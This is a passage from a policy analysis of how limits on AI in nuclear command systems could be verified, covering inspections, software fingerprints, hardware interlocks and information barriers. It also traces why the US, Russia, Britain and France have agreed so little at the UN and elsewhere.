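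The left side treats a successful programme as discovered, because the model assumes that a state will reveal a new weapon to gain bargaining power. But a state could hide a launch program for years, so for software the left side shrinks to roughly δτS. Suppose the deal is worth 100 to the government and the forbidden program is worth 20. Installing the program succeeds 90% of the time and costs almost nothing, and the government values the future as much as the present. It will then keep the deal only if the chance of detection is at least 18%. If the program were worth only 5, a 4.5% chance would be enough. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a weak check can protect an agreement that few governments want to break.

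Even a weak check of a nuclear command system can reveal damaging information. An inspector who follows a launch order through the network learns which relay stations carry it and which backups take over. Anyone who obtained a copy of a warning model could spend as long as they liked searching for sensor data that would fool it. The host can't take this information back after the visit, and a rival could use it to prevent retaliation, whereas a stolen warhead design would help the rival build a warhead.

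Iraq in the 1990s was in a similar position. The office that had hidden its weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it meant exposing his security arrangements to a government that was trying to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors even after suspending the programmes, and senior American officials took this as proof that he was hiding weapons. Russia or the United States would have equally good reasons to keep inspectors out of a command centre, and its rival could draw the same wrong conclusion.

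### An inspection from declaration to update

Suppose the United States and Russia agree not to use machine-learning programs anywhere between a launch order and the missile. The agreement would allow rule-based software to encode an order and send it on, but would forbid a machine-learning program that chooses a route around a damaged relay.

Each side begins with a declaration. For one missile base, the host lists 40 machines that handle launch orders and states that all of them run rule-based software. The declaration does not prove that this is true, but it is useful because any undeclared machine found later would be a violation, whatever software it ran.

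Inspectors then visit the base. They compare serial numbers with the list and follow the cables from machine to machine. By evening, they can confirm that the 40 machines are connected as the host described. But they can't tell what the machines are running. The absence of special AI chips is only weak evidence that the machines aren't running AI, because a model with a million internal values, each stored in one byte, takes up about as much space as a photograph and runs on an old office computer. They also can't rule out another route to the missiles, such as a radio receiver that the host never mentioned.

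On the second day, the inspectors test the system with valid and invalid practice orders, checking that it passes on the valid ones and rejects the rest. This is good evidence of how the system treats ordinary orders. It doesn't show whether a learned model produced the answers, because such a model can give exactly the same answers as a set of rules.

A cheating host could also add a secret trigger. If one particular 64-bit number switched on the forbidden program, a million random tests would have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding it. Inspectors would learn much more from the source code, but they would also learn where the system is weak, and they would still have to confirm that the machines were running that code.

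The next morning, the host's engineers install a security update on 12 of the 40 machines. The update may be innocent, since every network needs repairs and the visit itself may have exposed a flaw. But those 12 machines no longer run the software that was tested.

Negotiators could ban updates, but that would leave known flaws for attackers to exploit. They could instead require notice of each update, but each notice would be another declaration to take on trust. Return visits at the notice New START allowed would also achieve little, because engineers would have more than a day to restore the approved software and could do it within minutes. To detect changes between visits, inspectors would need an instrument that monitored the machines continuously, and no nuclear power is likely to accept a rival's instrument inside its launch network.

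### Checking the wiring instead of the code

Negotiators could avoid much of this difficulty by having inspectors check hardware that works the same way whatever the software does. One example would be a sealed metal box on the last stretch of cable before the missile. It would contain two switches, too far apart for one person to close both, and the launch signal could pass only while both were closed. An inspector could trace the wire through the switches. If the signal could reach the missile only through the box, no program could launch the missile without those two people.

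This does not prove that the agreement in the example is being kept, because a learned model could still draft or route the order at an earlier stage. The box is better suited to checking a ban on launch without a human decision than a ban on learned models, and for most purposes the launch ban is more important.

The host could keep inspectors away from the rest of the network. It could set out ten identical boxes and let the inspectors choose one to take apart and others to install under numbered seals. A broken seal would later show that someone had opened a box. Existing launch systems would probably need new hardware, because a modern crew's keys typically send a coded electronic message rather than simply closing a circuit.

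A hardware rule could also limit memory. A device with 64 kilobytes of memory can't hold a language model, though it could hold a very small network of up to about 64,000 one-byte values. Negotiators would have to agree on a size they considered harmless. Such a rule will become harder to introduce as states modernise their command systems. Wehsener and colleagues noted in 2023 that many American systems were still analogue and that their replacements would probably depend more on software.

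Separation can also fail after the inspectors have left. The Stuxnet malware reached Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 even though their control network had no internet connection. After such an attack, the seals on the box would still be intact and two people would still have to close the switches, but those people might be acting on a false order.

Checking the seals and wiring would not reveal a second launch route. Russia's Perimeter system sent its orders by radio, so a box on the normal cable would have given inspectors no information about it. Inspectors could look for unexplained antennas and receivers at the launcher, but nuclear forces need backup links, and states would be very reluctant to show where they all are.

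### Digital fingerprints

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a program of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing one character of the program gives a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the program from its number or to make a second program with the same number.

A government can use a cryptographic fingerprint to commit itself to a software version without revealing it. It adds a long random number to the program, computes the fingerprint of the two together and gives the result to its rival. The random number stops the rival from testing whether the fingerprint belongs to a commercial program it already has. At a later visit, the government lets a reading device compute the fingerprint again from the memory of a machine the inspectors have chosen. If the two fingerprints match, the program is the one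 the government committed to.

The commitment doesn't show that the program complies with the agreement. A host could commit to a forbidden model on the first day and pass every later check, but it would leave a record that it couldn't change. The two governments could agree to open their old commitments after ten years, when the software was out of service, and let experts examine the software. An official planning to cheat would then know that exposure was likely eventually. However, it might come too late to prevent a war, and a government could refuse to open the files.

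The fingerprint also has to come from the program that is running. If the machine computes it, the machine can be rigged to report the fingerprint of a clean copy. To guard against this, some commercial computers have a security chip that records the software loaded at start-up and signs the record with a secret key, a method called attestation. This works well for a company checking its own laptops, but in a treaty the host has physical control of the chip, and possibly of the factory that made it, and may be able to extract the key.

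*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests several ways rivals could come to trust such hardware. They could design it together and justify every choice to each other. They could also each supply a processor for the device, which would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. That might be acceptable in a data centre, but in a launch system a rival could block retaliation by having its processor give a different output at the right moment. The paired processors should instead go in the inspectors' reading device.

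Random testing is also weaker for command systems than for commercial chips. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one device in every thousand would give about a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered devices. A command network might have only 50 devices of a given kind, and a cheat might need to alter only one. Inspectors who took apart two of the 50 would have a 4% chance of finding it, and would need to take apart 45 for a 90% chance.

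Aarne and Petrie considered whether a chip could prove that a drone or other military system requires a human in the loop, an idea they called "quite speculative". A government could stop providing the proof at any time or swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war began. Such proofs might still work if both sides wanted them and each could stop providing them when the other did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a related proposal for "receipts" that would show which model a chip had run and whether safeguards against military use were in place.

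### A green light or a red light

Britain and Norway began working in 2007 on the similar problem of how a state without nuclear weapons could confirm that a nuclear power had dismantled a warhead. The Norwegians could not lawfully learn how a British warhead was designed, so the two countries had to find a way for inspectors to examine one without learning its design.

Britain and Norway practised an inspection in Norway in 2009 with their roles reversed. Norwegians guarded a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, and British specialists inspected its dismantlement. The hosts used managed access, which lets inspectors in under conditions that protect secrets. Escorts led the inspectors along a fixed route past covered equipment, and the inspectors tracked the bomb's parts by putting seals on their containers.

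The two countries also built a prototype information barrier. A detector measures the gamma rays coming from a closed container, and a computer inside the same unit compares them with agreed criteria. The inspectors see only a green or red light. The detailed readings could reveal the weapon's design, so they never leave the unit.

The host may fear that such a device stores the readings, and the inspectors may fear that it shows green whatever it measures. Britain and Norway therefore designed theirs jointly and kept it simple. A further safeguard is to build several identical units and let the inspectors pick one for the measurement and another to take apart. No state has yet used the UK–Norway device to verify a treaty, but inspectors used a simpler instrument under the INF Treaty. Fujimoto and Benz describe how it measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20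 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

An information barrier for software could let inspectors check a program without seeing its secret code. A device would read the code, compare it with the program's declared fingerprint and show a green light if they matched. Building such a barrier looks feasible, though no government is known to have done so for nuclear command.

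A barrier that shows red whenever it finds a learned model would be much harder to build. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at known energies, and nobody can switch them off. A model's internal values look like any other table of numbers, such as a map or a list of radio frequencies. An engineer can also turn a small model into a long series of ordinary if-then rules. The barrier could therefore confirm that a program hadn't changed, but not how it was made.

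### Demonstrations and insiders

Inspectors could learn something by watching a launch exercise. The host could show them that nothing happens when a valid order arrives and one crew member leaves a key unturned. The inspectors should choose which key, so that the host can't prepare a single convincing case. This would give evidence about that launch centre on that day, and would disclose little about how crews work that isn't already known.

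A demonstration is convincing only if it shows the disputed property. In January 2019, Russia displayed the canister and launcher of its 9M729 missile, which the United States said violated the INF Treaty. The United States and its main allies did not attend, arguing that a static display could not show the missile's range. Similarly, an exercise with a human crew would not reassure observers who are worried about a separate automatic system that is switched off at the time.

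Insiders can reveal what a state would never show inspectors. Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from former Soviet officers, and UN inspectors learned of hidden Iraqi weapons work after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list six ways to check rules on large AI systems, including whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They consider these three simpler and closer to ready than new hardware, but say that success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

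A secret is more likely to get out when more people know it. If each person has a 1% chance of disclosing it in a given year, independently of the others, a secret shared by 500 people has about a 99% chance of getting out that year. With 20 people, the chance is about 18%. A handful of engineers could install a launch program, so it would be easier to keep secret than a battleship, which takes a whole shipyard to build. The chance of a leak also depends on how open the country is. An American engineer could go to Congress or a newspaper, but a Russian one would risk a treason charge, so American secrets would be more likely to get out than Russian ones.

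A government that learns of a violation in this way may also be unable to say so. Publishing the evidence could expose the source and cut off further information, and an accusation without evidence is easy to deny.

| Method | What exists | What nuclear command would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware separation | Interlocks, seals and one-way links, in ordinary use | A launch component that rivals may inspect |
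| Software fingerprints | Standard commercial technique | A reading device that both sides trust, and rules for updates |
| Chips that attest to their software | Commercial versions; treaty versions only proposed | Protection against a host that controls the chip |
| Managed access | In use under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties | Rules for command sites |
| Information barriers | Neutron measurements under the INF Treaty; the UK–Norway prototype | A version for software |
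| Demonstrations | Used under New START for new types of weapon | Agreement on what visitors may choose to test |
| Intelligence and insiders | In use; international whistleblower programmes only proposed | Safe ways for insiders to report |

### Why monitoring data centres would not solve the problem

Researchers have done far more work on verifying limits on the largest AI models, which companies train on thousands of specialised chips. They can draw on the history of nuclear inspections, because *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds similar difficulties in both fields, such as protecting secrets and keeping track of technology with civilian uses. But their schemes depend on the computing being done on a large scale. Baker and colleagues deal with the use of thousands of chips over several months. Their six methods rely on people, security features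 in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use.

Large sites are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects that intelligence agencies already know where the big data centres are. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 top-end chips. The paper concludes that searching for hidden sites becomes unmanageable as the sites get smaller. One search of public sources found facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites.

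A model for a warning centre could be far below that size. Suppose it has 10 million internal values and trains on a billion examples. Training takes roughly six calculations per value per example, or 6 × 10¹⁶ in all:

6 × 10⁷ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁶

One modern AI chip doing 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would finish the work in ten minutes, after about 6 × 10¹⁶ calculations. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models from 10²⁵ calculations, more than 100 million times as many. Ten minutes' work by one chip would not stand out in a satellite picture or an electricity bill.

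*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that measurements of power use alone set only a weak limit on hidden computing, even at a known data centre. Chips could keep better records themselves, but the technology isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most needed for treaties were the least developed. It cites an estimate that chips able to count their own calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

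Better chips still wouldn't be enough to verify an agreement on AI in nuclear command. A military may not need to train a model, since it can copy a published one onto a classified network. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. They think only two of their six methods, the features built into chips and the taps on data links, might reveal small-scale use of an advanced model. In a command network, a data tap would give inspectors the access that the transparency trade-off makes unacceptable.

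Some of the research could help indirectly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a verification project at one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, some of which already work on nuclear verification. Its staff could test a software-reading device or try to defeat a sealed launch switch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that imperfect checks can be useful when combined. Three independent checks, each with a 7% chance of detecting a violation, would together have about a 20% chance, slightly above the 18% needed in the earlier illustration.

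### How far each limit could be checked

The five candidate limits differ widely in how easily compliance could be checked. The grades below assume that Russia and the Western powers would accept some inspections, but not free access to each other's command networks.

| Limit | What others could observe | What could escape them | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons on long-range uncrewed vehicles | Test flights, special submarines, storage sites | Crewed aircraft that can also fly without a crew | High for Poseidon and Burevestnik, low for bombers |
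| Tracking by autonomous vessels | Vessels near bases, and some followers at sea | Quiet vessels in the open ocean; analysis of satellite pictures | Moderate near bases, low elsewhere |
| Launch without a human decision | Switches and crews at declared launchers | A hidden second system | Low to moderate |
| Attacks on command networks that software starts | Damage, and sometimes its source | Whether a person gave the order | Low |
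| High-risk models in warning and decision support | Declarations, purchases, reports from insiders | Almost any model on a classified network | Very low |

The limit on uncrewed vehicles scores best on verification because it resembles older arms control. Satellites can count the submarines built to carry Poseidon, and a nuclear reactor inside a missile or torpedo is evidence that the weapon can travel for a long time. An uncrewed bomber is harder to identify, since the aircraft may look the same from outside with or without a pilot aboard.

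A submarine captain who reports a violation of a limit on tracking confirms to the other side that it has found a submarine, and roughly where. This reveals little near a base, because the other side already knows that submarines pass through there. In the open ocean, a navy might prefer to lose the follower without reporting it.

A ban on all attacks on command networks would be easier to check than a ban on only those that software starts on its own. The victim would need to show only that an attack happened and where it came from, although attribution would remain difficult. Under the narrower ban, the victim would also have to establish who or what made the decision, and the attacker could always say that an officer gave the order.

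The moratorium on high-risk models comes last because it combines every difficulty. The software may be small, it would be deep inside the command system, and officials could use it without any change visible to a visiting inspector. Purchasing records and job advertisements might show that a government was interested in a language model for crisis advice, but they would reveal little about whether the president's staff consulted it.

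### When an unverified agreement is worth having

Governments have sometimes made commitments they couldn't check. In autumn 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced that they would withdraw and destroy thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, with no inspections. Washington later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised, but both sides did remove a great many weapons, largely because, as the Soviet Union broke up, each had come to see them as a danger to itself.

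The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme while belonging to it. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989. The Soviet cheating was dangerous, but it did not make the American decision to give up biological weapons a mistake. The United States had made that decision in 1969 because it saw little military use for them.

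Both cases suggest that an unverified agreement makes sense when a government would want to follow the rule even if its rival broke it. A ban on launching nuclear weapons without a human decision meets this condition for the United States, Britain and France. If Russia secretly automated its launch system, they would be in more danger, but automating their own would not reduce it. The temptation to cheat is also fairly small, since a secret system can't deter anyone. The temptation is larger for Russia, which worries more about losing its leaders in a first strike.

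A ban on tracking submarines in the open ocean fails the test. A navy that stopped while its rival continued would lose information about the forces that threaten it and get nothing in return. The moratorium on high-risk models passes it only in part. A government that believes these models give bad advice loses nothing by waiting, whatever others do. If it later comes to believe their advice is good, it will suspect its rivals of using them and have no way to check.

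Suspicion of this kind is itself harmful. According to the Observer Research Foundation, states without nuclear weapons already argue that rivals fear each other more because it is hard to verify how far AI has entered nuclear command. An agreement could make this worse by giving each side a rule to accuse the other of breaking. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. When Washington accused Moscow in 2014 of testing a banned missile, there were no inspectors to settle the matter, and the dispute ended with the treaty's collapse five years later.

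An unverified rule does the most harm if a government relies on it and relaxes its own precautions. British planners shouldn't remove a safeguard against false alarms just because Russia has promised to keep humans in its warning centres. The rule can still change behaviour inside each country if legislators turn it into national law. An engineer told to connect a model to a launch system could then refuse on legal grounds, and auditors who already have access to the network could check for such a connection without revealing anything to a rival.

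## Why have the governments not agreed?

Verification problems can explain why there is no treaty on the software in nuclear command systems, but not why the four Euro-Atlantic nuclear powers have agreed so little on steps that need no verification. American and Russian duty officers could rehearse a message about a runaway AI agent without showing each other any code, but neither government is publicly known to have proposed it. In 2025, all four even voted against a UN text asking for human control over nuclear command, though all four now say they maintain such control.

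### The vote on resolution 80/23

Mexico began consulting other governments on the text in July 2025. It submitted a draft in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the United Nations. The draft went to the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly. Mexico's delegate told the committee that the draft would cost nothing and create no new process (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

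The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as resolution 80/23, has four operative paragraphs:

- The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this control and ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. They should also tell other governments, voluntarily and without harming their own security, how they put these policies into practice.
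- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
- It places the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026.

None of this is binding, because the Assembly can only make recommendations to its members on such matters, even when it uses the word "demands".

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. The full UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. China, India and Pakistan abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026), and the other six voted against. In the committee, the only other opponents were Argentina and Burundi, so none of NATO's 29 non-nuclear members joined the United States, Britain and France in voting no.

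A second vote suggests that the four powers object for different reasons. The Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI, which provides for informal exchanges among governments in Geneva. The United Nations reported a vote of 167 to 5, with five abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed this text too, along with Burundi, Israel and North Korea. Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained. The British and French objection therefore seems to concern nuclear weapons, while the United States and Russia seem to object to UN texts on military AI more generally.

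Before the committee vote, Russia's delegate objected that separating AI in nuclear command from the wider question of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that talks on the subject belong mainly among states with nuclear weapons. He also called the resolution premature because governments have no shared definition of AI or human control, an objection Russia has raised elsewhere.

In opposing the broader text, the American delegation warned against "a global governance regime" that would bring a critical technology under central control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records the American delegate saying that the obstacle to nuclear disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and blaming China and Russia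 for failing to engage in meaningful arms control.

The three Western powers may also have objected to the wording. They have promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision, whereas the resolution covers the whole command system. Read strictly, it could apply to a program that routes messages around a broken relay. The preamble also describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of deterrence. Britain and France voted against the resolution even though its preamble takes note, with apparent approval, of their own pledge of human control.

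Softer wording might not have changed many of these votes. Egypt's delegate complained that the sponsors had already given up much of the text's ambition and that nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland voted yes and thanked Mexico for narrowing the draft, but said it neglected what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons and left the follow-up vague. Mexico's concessions probably won over some hesitant governments, but they did not win over any nuclear-armed state.

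The argument has since continued at the UN. In the First Committee's October 2026 debate, the United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. In early December, 75 states at a review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control and warned about AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported.

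### Two meetings in 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference was a more promising setting, because the treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and all of them attend. Several groups of countries asked for action on AI in their papers for the 2026 conference, and the United States and Russia both affirmed a human role in nuclear decisions in their national reports. But the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row.

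In 2022, Russia alone blocked the final text. This time several countries were ready to do so, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Chatham House attributes the failure partly to the war in Iran and partly to the five nuclear-weapon states' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. It also describes splits among those five states.

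The conference works by consensus, so even an uncontroversial sentence on AI would have been lost with the rest of the document. If a final text had to settle ten disputes, each with an independent 80% chance of being settled, the chance of settling all ten would be only about 11%. The failure in May is therefore poor evidence of what governments think about AI.

The third REAIM summit on military AI is better evidence, because each country could decide for itself whether to endorse the text. SIPRI noted that the organisers had to postpone the summit, which met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, including Britain and France but not the United States or China. In 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's text, which contained a sentence on nuclear weapons.

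American policy on the nuclear sentence barely changed in those two years. Donald Trump's government repeated the human "in the loop" pledge in May 2026, three months after refusing to sign in Spain. Washington seems willing to make the promise in its own documents but not in texts that many governments have negotiated. The next REAIM summit, due in Nairobi in April 2027, will show whether that changes.

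### The war in Ukraine and the end of New START

In June 2023, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, offered Russia talks without preconditions on what should follow New START. He also suggested that the P5 agree on missile launch notices, crisis communication channels and a human in the loop for nuclear command. In January 2024, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected the offer of talks, saying that Russia saw no basis for them while the West was trying to defeat it in Ukraine. Western governments were also reluctant, because a signing ceremony with Vladimir Putin would have looked like a reward.

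Earlier wars did not always have this effect. In May 1972, Richard Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main port, which Soviet ships were using to deliver supplies. Later that month he went to Moscow and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement limiting missiles. Representatives of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement during the same visit. Both governments had decided that the agreements were in their interest whatever happened in Vietnam.

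The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made it impossible to ratify the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II). Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the treaty never entered into force. Both sides still largely kept to its limits informally until 1986.

The war in Ukraine probably has a similar effect today. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and few senators would want to defend a new one with Russia during the war, so the war blocks a treaty for now. Voluntary measures are more awkward because of the war but still possible. A protocol for incident messages would not need a Senate vote, and Russia's warning before it fired the Oreshnik missile shows that working contacts can survive.

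Hostility over Ukraine is also becoming a less complete explanation. In November 2026, the Reuters report *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) described American allies' unease about Trump's increasingly close relationship with Putin. If hostility over Ukraine were the only obstacle, a warmer relationship should have made at least a small agreement on AI possible.

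The end of New START does less direct damage, because the treaty did not cover AI. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired in February 2026 without a formal arrangement to keep the limits, and he said he wanted a better treaty.

The two sides no longer meet regularly. Under the treaty, a joint commission of diplomats and officers was supposed to meet at least twice a year to deal with practical problems, and either side could have raised a question about warning software there without much publicity. Now they would have to arrange a special meeting, and any new delegation would face a long list of disputes about warheads before it reached AI. This slows work on both voluntary measures and a new treaty but doesn't prevent either.

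### Russia's conditions

Russia has said for years that nuclear talks must cover everything that affects the strategic balance, including missile defence. It takes the same position on AI in its statement on resolution 80/23. This is partly a bargaining tactic, since such a broad demand makes it easy to avoid an agreement. But AI and missile defence are in fact connected.

A Russian planner would not want to discuss AI tracking software separately from missile defences, because better tracking could make those defences more effective against Russian retaliation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Russia has 1,500 warheads ready to fire and American defences can stop 100 of them. If Russia fires first, 1,400 get through. If an American first strike leaves Russia with only 150 warheads, the same defences stop two-thirds of its retaliation. If AI-assisted tracking of submarines and mobile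 launchers cuts the survivors to 100, the defences could in principle stop them all, though real defences would do much worse.

The United States acknowledged in New START's preamble that offensive and defensive weapons are related. But it has accepted no limits on missile defence since it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump's planned Golden Dome system would include interceptors in space. If Russia insists on limits on missile defence, the two governments cannot agree a treaty on tracking.

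The connection to missile defence is much weaker for other measures. Neither a promise not to launch without a human decision nor an incident message would change how many Russian warheads survive an attack. Russia can still link these measures to missile defence, but it would be withholding something that also protects Russia.

Russia's other condition is that any return to discussions take the British and French arsenals into account, as Putin said when he suspended Russia's part in New START in February 2023. Britain and France together have roughly 515 warheads, a third of the 1,550 that New START allowed each side to deploy. That is enough to matter in talks about a new ceiling, particularly since France has decided to build more.

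Britain and France have long answered that the United States and Russia must first reduce their much larger arsenals. The Soviet Union also demanded that British and French weapons count in the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, but it eventually dropped the demand and signed the INF Treaty, which did not cover them. Russia could do the same if it wanted an agreement badly enough.

A rule about AI would not require anybody to count British and French warheads. Britain and France would only have to accept the same rule as Russia and the United States. Putin's condition is therefore a serious obstacle to a new treaty on warhead numbers and a modest one to a treaty on AI, but it is no obstacle to voluntary measures.

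### British and French secrecy

Britain and France might still be difficult partners in a treaty, because small nuclear forces depend heavily on secrecy. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing figures for its operational stockpile and its deployed warheads and missiles. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said that France would increase its arsenal and stop disclosing its size. Both governments want an attacker to be unsure what it would face.

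A leak about how orders reach submarines would also hurt Britain more than the United States, which has bombers and silo-based missiles as well. London would therefore have good reason to refuse inspections of communications software even if Washington and Moscow accepted them.

Warning software is less sensitive for these two governments than the secrecy around it might suggest. Neither relies on launching its missiles before an attack arrives, so a rival would gain relatively little from learning that a British officer must compare satellite and radar data before forwarding an alarm. The two governments could describe such rules in public with less risk than Russia or the United States could.

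Their record fits this distinction, since both have joined declarations, including the one in Spain, that let each country describe its own practice. Secrecy is an obstacle to a treaty with inspections, but it can't explain their vote against resolution 80/23, which involved no inspections and expressly protected national security. They more likely did not want a majority made up of states without nuclear weapons to set standards for them, and preferred to stay close to the United States. France explained the three Western powers' votes jointly in its *Explanation of vote* (2025), and called the Non-Proliferation Treaty the foundation of their work towards disarmament.

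### American competition with China

The United States' reluctance has more to do with China than with Russia. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions and closer cooperation. According to the Russian technology site CNews, Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead. His government believes that a limit agreed with Russia alone would restrict the United States but not China.

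China doesn't accept the reasoning behind this. Its delegate told the First Committee in 2025 that the states with the largest arsenals should cut them first, to create the conditions for others to join. In July 2024, Beijing also suspended arms control consultations with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan.

Under the governments' current conditions, none of them will go first. The United States wants China included, and Russia wants Britain and France included, but all three are waiting for American and Russian reductions. These conditions are defensible for warheads, because an extra hundred on one side may matter to the others. Most of them make little sense for AI in nuclear command. Britain, for example, would be no worse off if it banned automated launch a year before China did.

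The American fear is also about a different kind of limit. A ceiling on the training of large AI models could cause American companies to lose their lead, whereas a ban on letting software launch missiles would not harm them. Washington has made this distinction in practice with China, by agreeing in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear use and in 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but not at the UN, where it opposed even the informal exchanges in Geneva.

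Competition with China probably rules out both a treaty that restricts advanced models and most UN texts on AI. It leaves room for voluntary measures that the White House can negotiate directly and drop if they stop suiting it, though such measures might not survive a change of president.

### What the allies want

NATO members without nuclear weapons have no vote on a launch, though several host weapons or radars that an enemy would want to destroy early in a war. They have a strong interest in knowing what part software plays in an American warning of attack, but they also want to keep the American security guarantee, and they may hesitate to press Washington for both.

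Allies have sometimes had more influence on arms control than their formal role suggests. In 1987, West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles that would have carried American warheads in a war. The Soviet Union wanted the INF Treaty to include them, but the United States said it could not trade away an ally's missiles. Chancellor Helmut Kohl removed the obstacle that August by offering to dismantle them if the treaty went through.

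A treaty today could face similar problems. Limits on missile defence would affect the American interceptor sites in Romania and Poland. A ban on following Russian submarines would worry Norway, Britain and every country that expects American reinforcements to arrive by sea. NATO's eastern members would be especially suspicious of a deal that Trump and Putin reached without them. Allies could delay an ambitious treaty or persuade American senators to oppose it.

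They are unlikely to object to voluntary statements about human control, judging by the First Committee vote and the views of American allies outside Europe. Australia and Japan both depend on American nuclear protection, but neither voted with the United States on resolution 80/23. Australia voted for it, and its delegate described it as an important signal that governments want human control over nuclear use. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and benefits of AI, but said it would continue to discuss the subject with Mexico.

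The allies could make more use of this freedom inside NATO. In the Nuclear Planning Group, they could ask American and British officials how AI contributes to warning and advice, without revealing the answer to Moscow. France would have to explain its own practice separately because it isn't a member of the group.

### What the leaders promised in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The leaders want to reform the UN, increase supplies of refined petroleum products and prevent the International Criminal Court from abusing its jurisdiction. In the last of the four points, they reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

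The declaration contains nothing about AI. It also gives no date for the dialogue, no level of representation and no list of subjects. The understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in major military operations, which Bessent reported the next day, is not in the text with Putin.

All five nuclear-weapon states, including Britain and France, had also issued the sentence about nuclear war before, in a joint statement on 3 January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and began to hint at nuclear use, so signing the sentence evidently does not stop a government from preparing a war that makes nuclear use more likely.

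The promise of a dialogue is more interesting because China had long refused to join the United States and Russia in nuclear arms talks, and Russia had refused to discuss nuclear risks while the West armed Ukraine. If officials from all three countries meet, China and Russia will both have relaxed their positions. Talks on reducing risks also require less of China than talks on limits, because nobody has to agree on how many warheads it may have.

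Leaving out Britain and France is a drawback for AI. They have been more willing than the three participants to support international texts on military AI, and they have nuclear forces that Russia insists on discussing. They would find it hard to join a declaration like this one because both belong to the International Criminal Court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Putin. However, the three leaders could hold the nuclear dialogue separately and invite Britain and France to the sessions on AI.

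Proliferation could also dominate the agenda, because the three governments have more practice discussing other countries' nuclear programmes than explaining their own command systems. An early agreement to include AI incidents on it would be a better sign than another statement about nuclear war.

### Where could they negotiate?

| Forum | Which of the four take part | How it decides | What it could do about AI |
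|---|---|---|---|
| P5 process | All four, with China | Consensus | Define terms; issue a joint pledge |
| US–Russian links | United States and Russia | Agreement between the two | Add incident messages and rehearse them |
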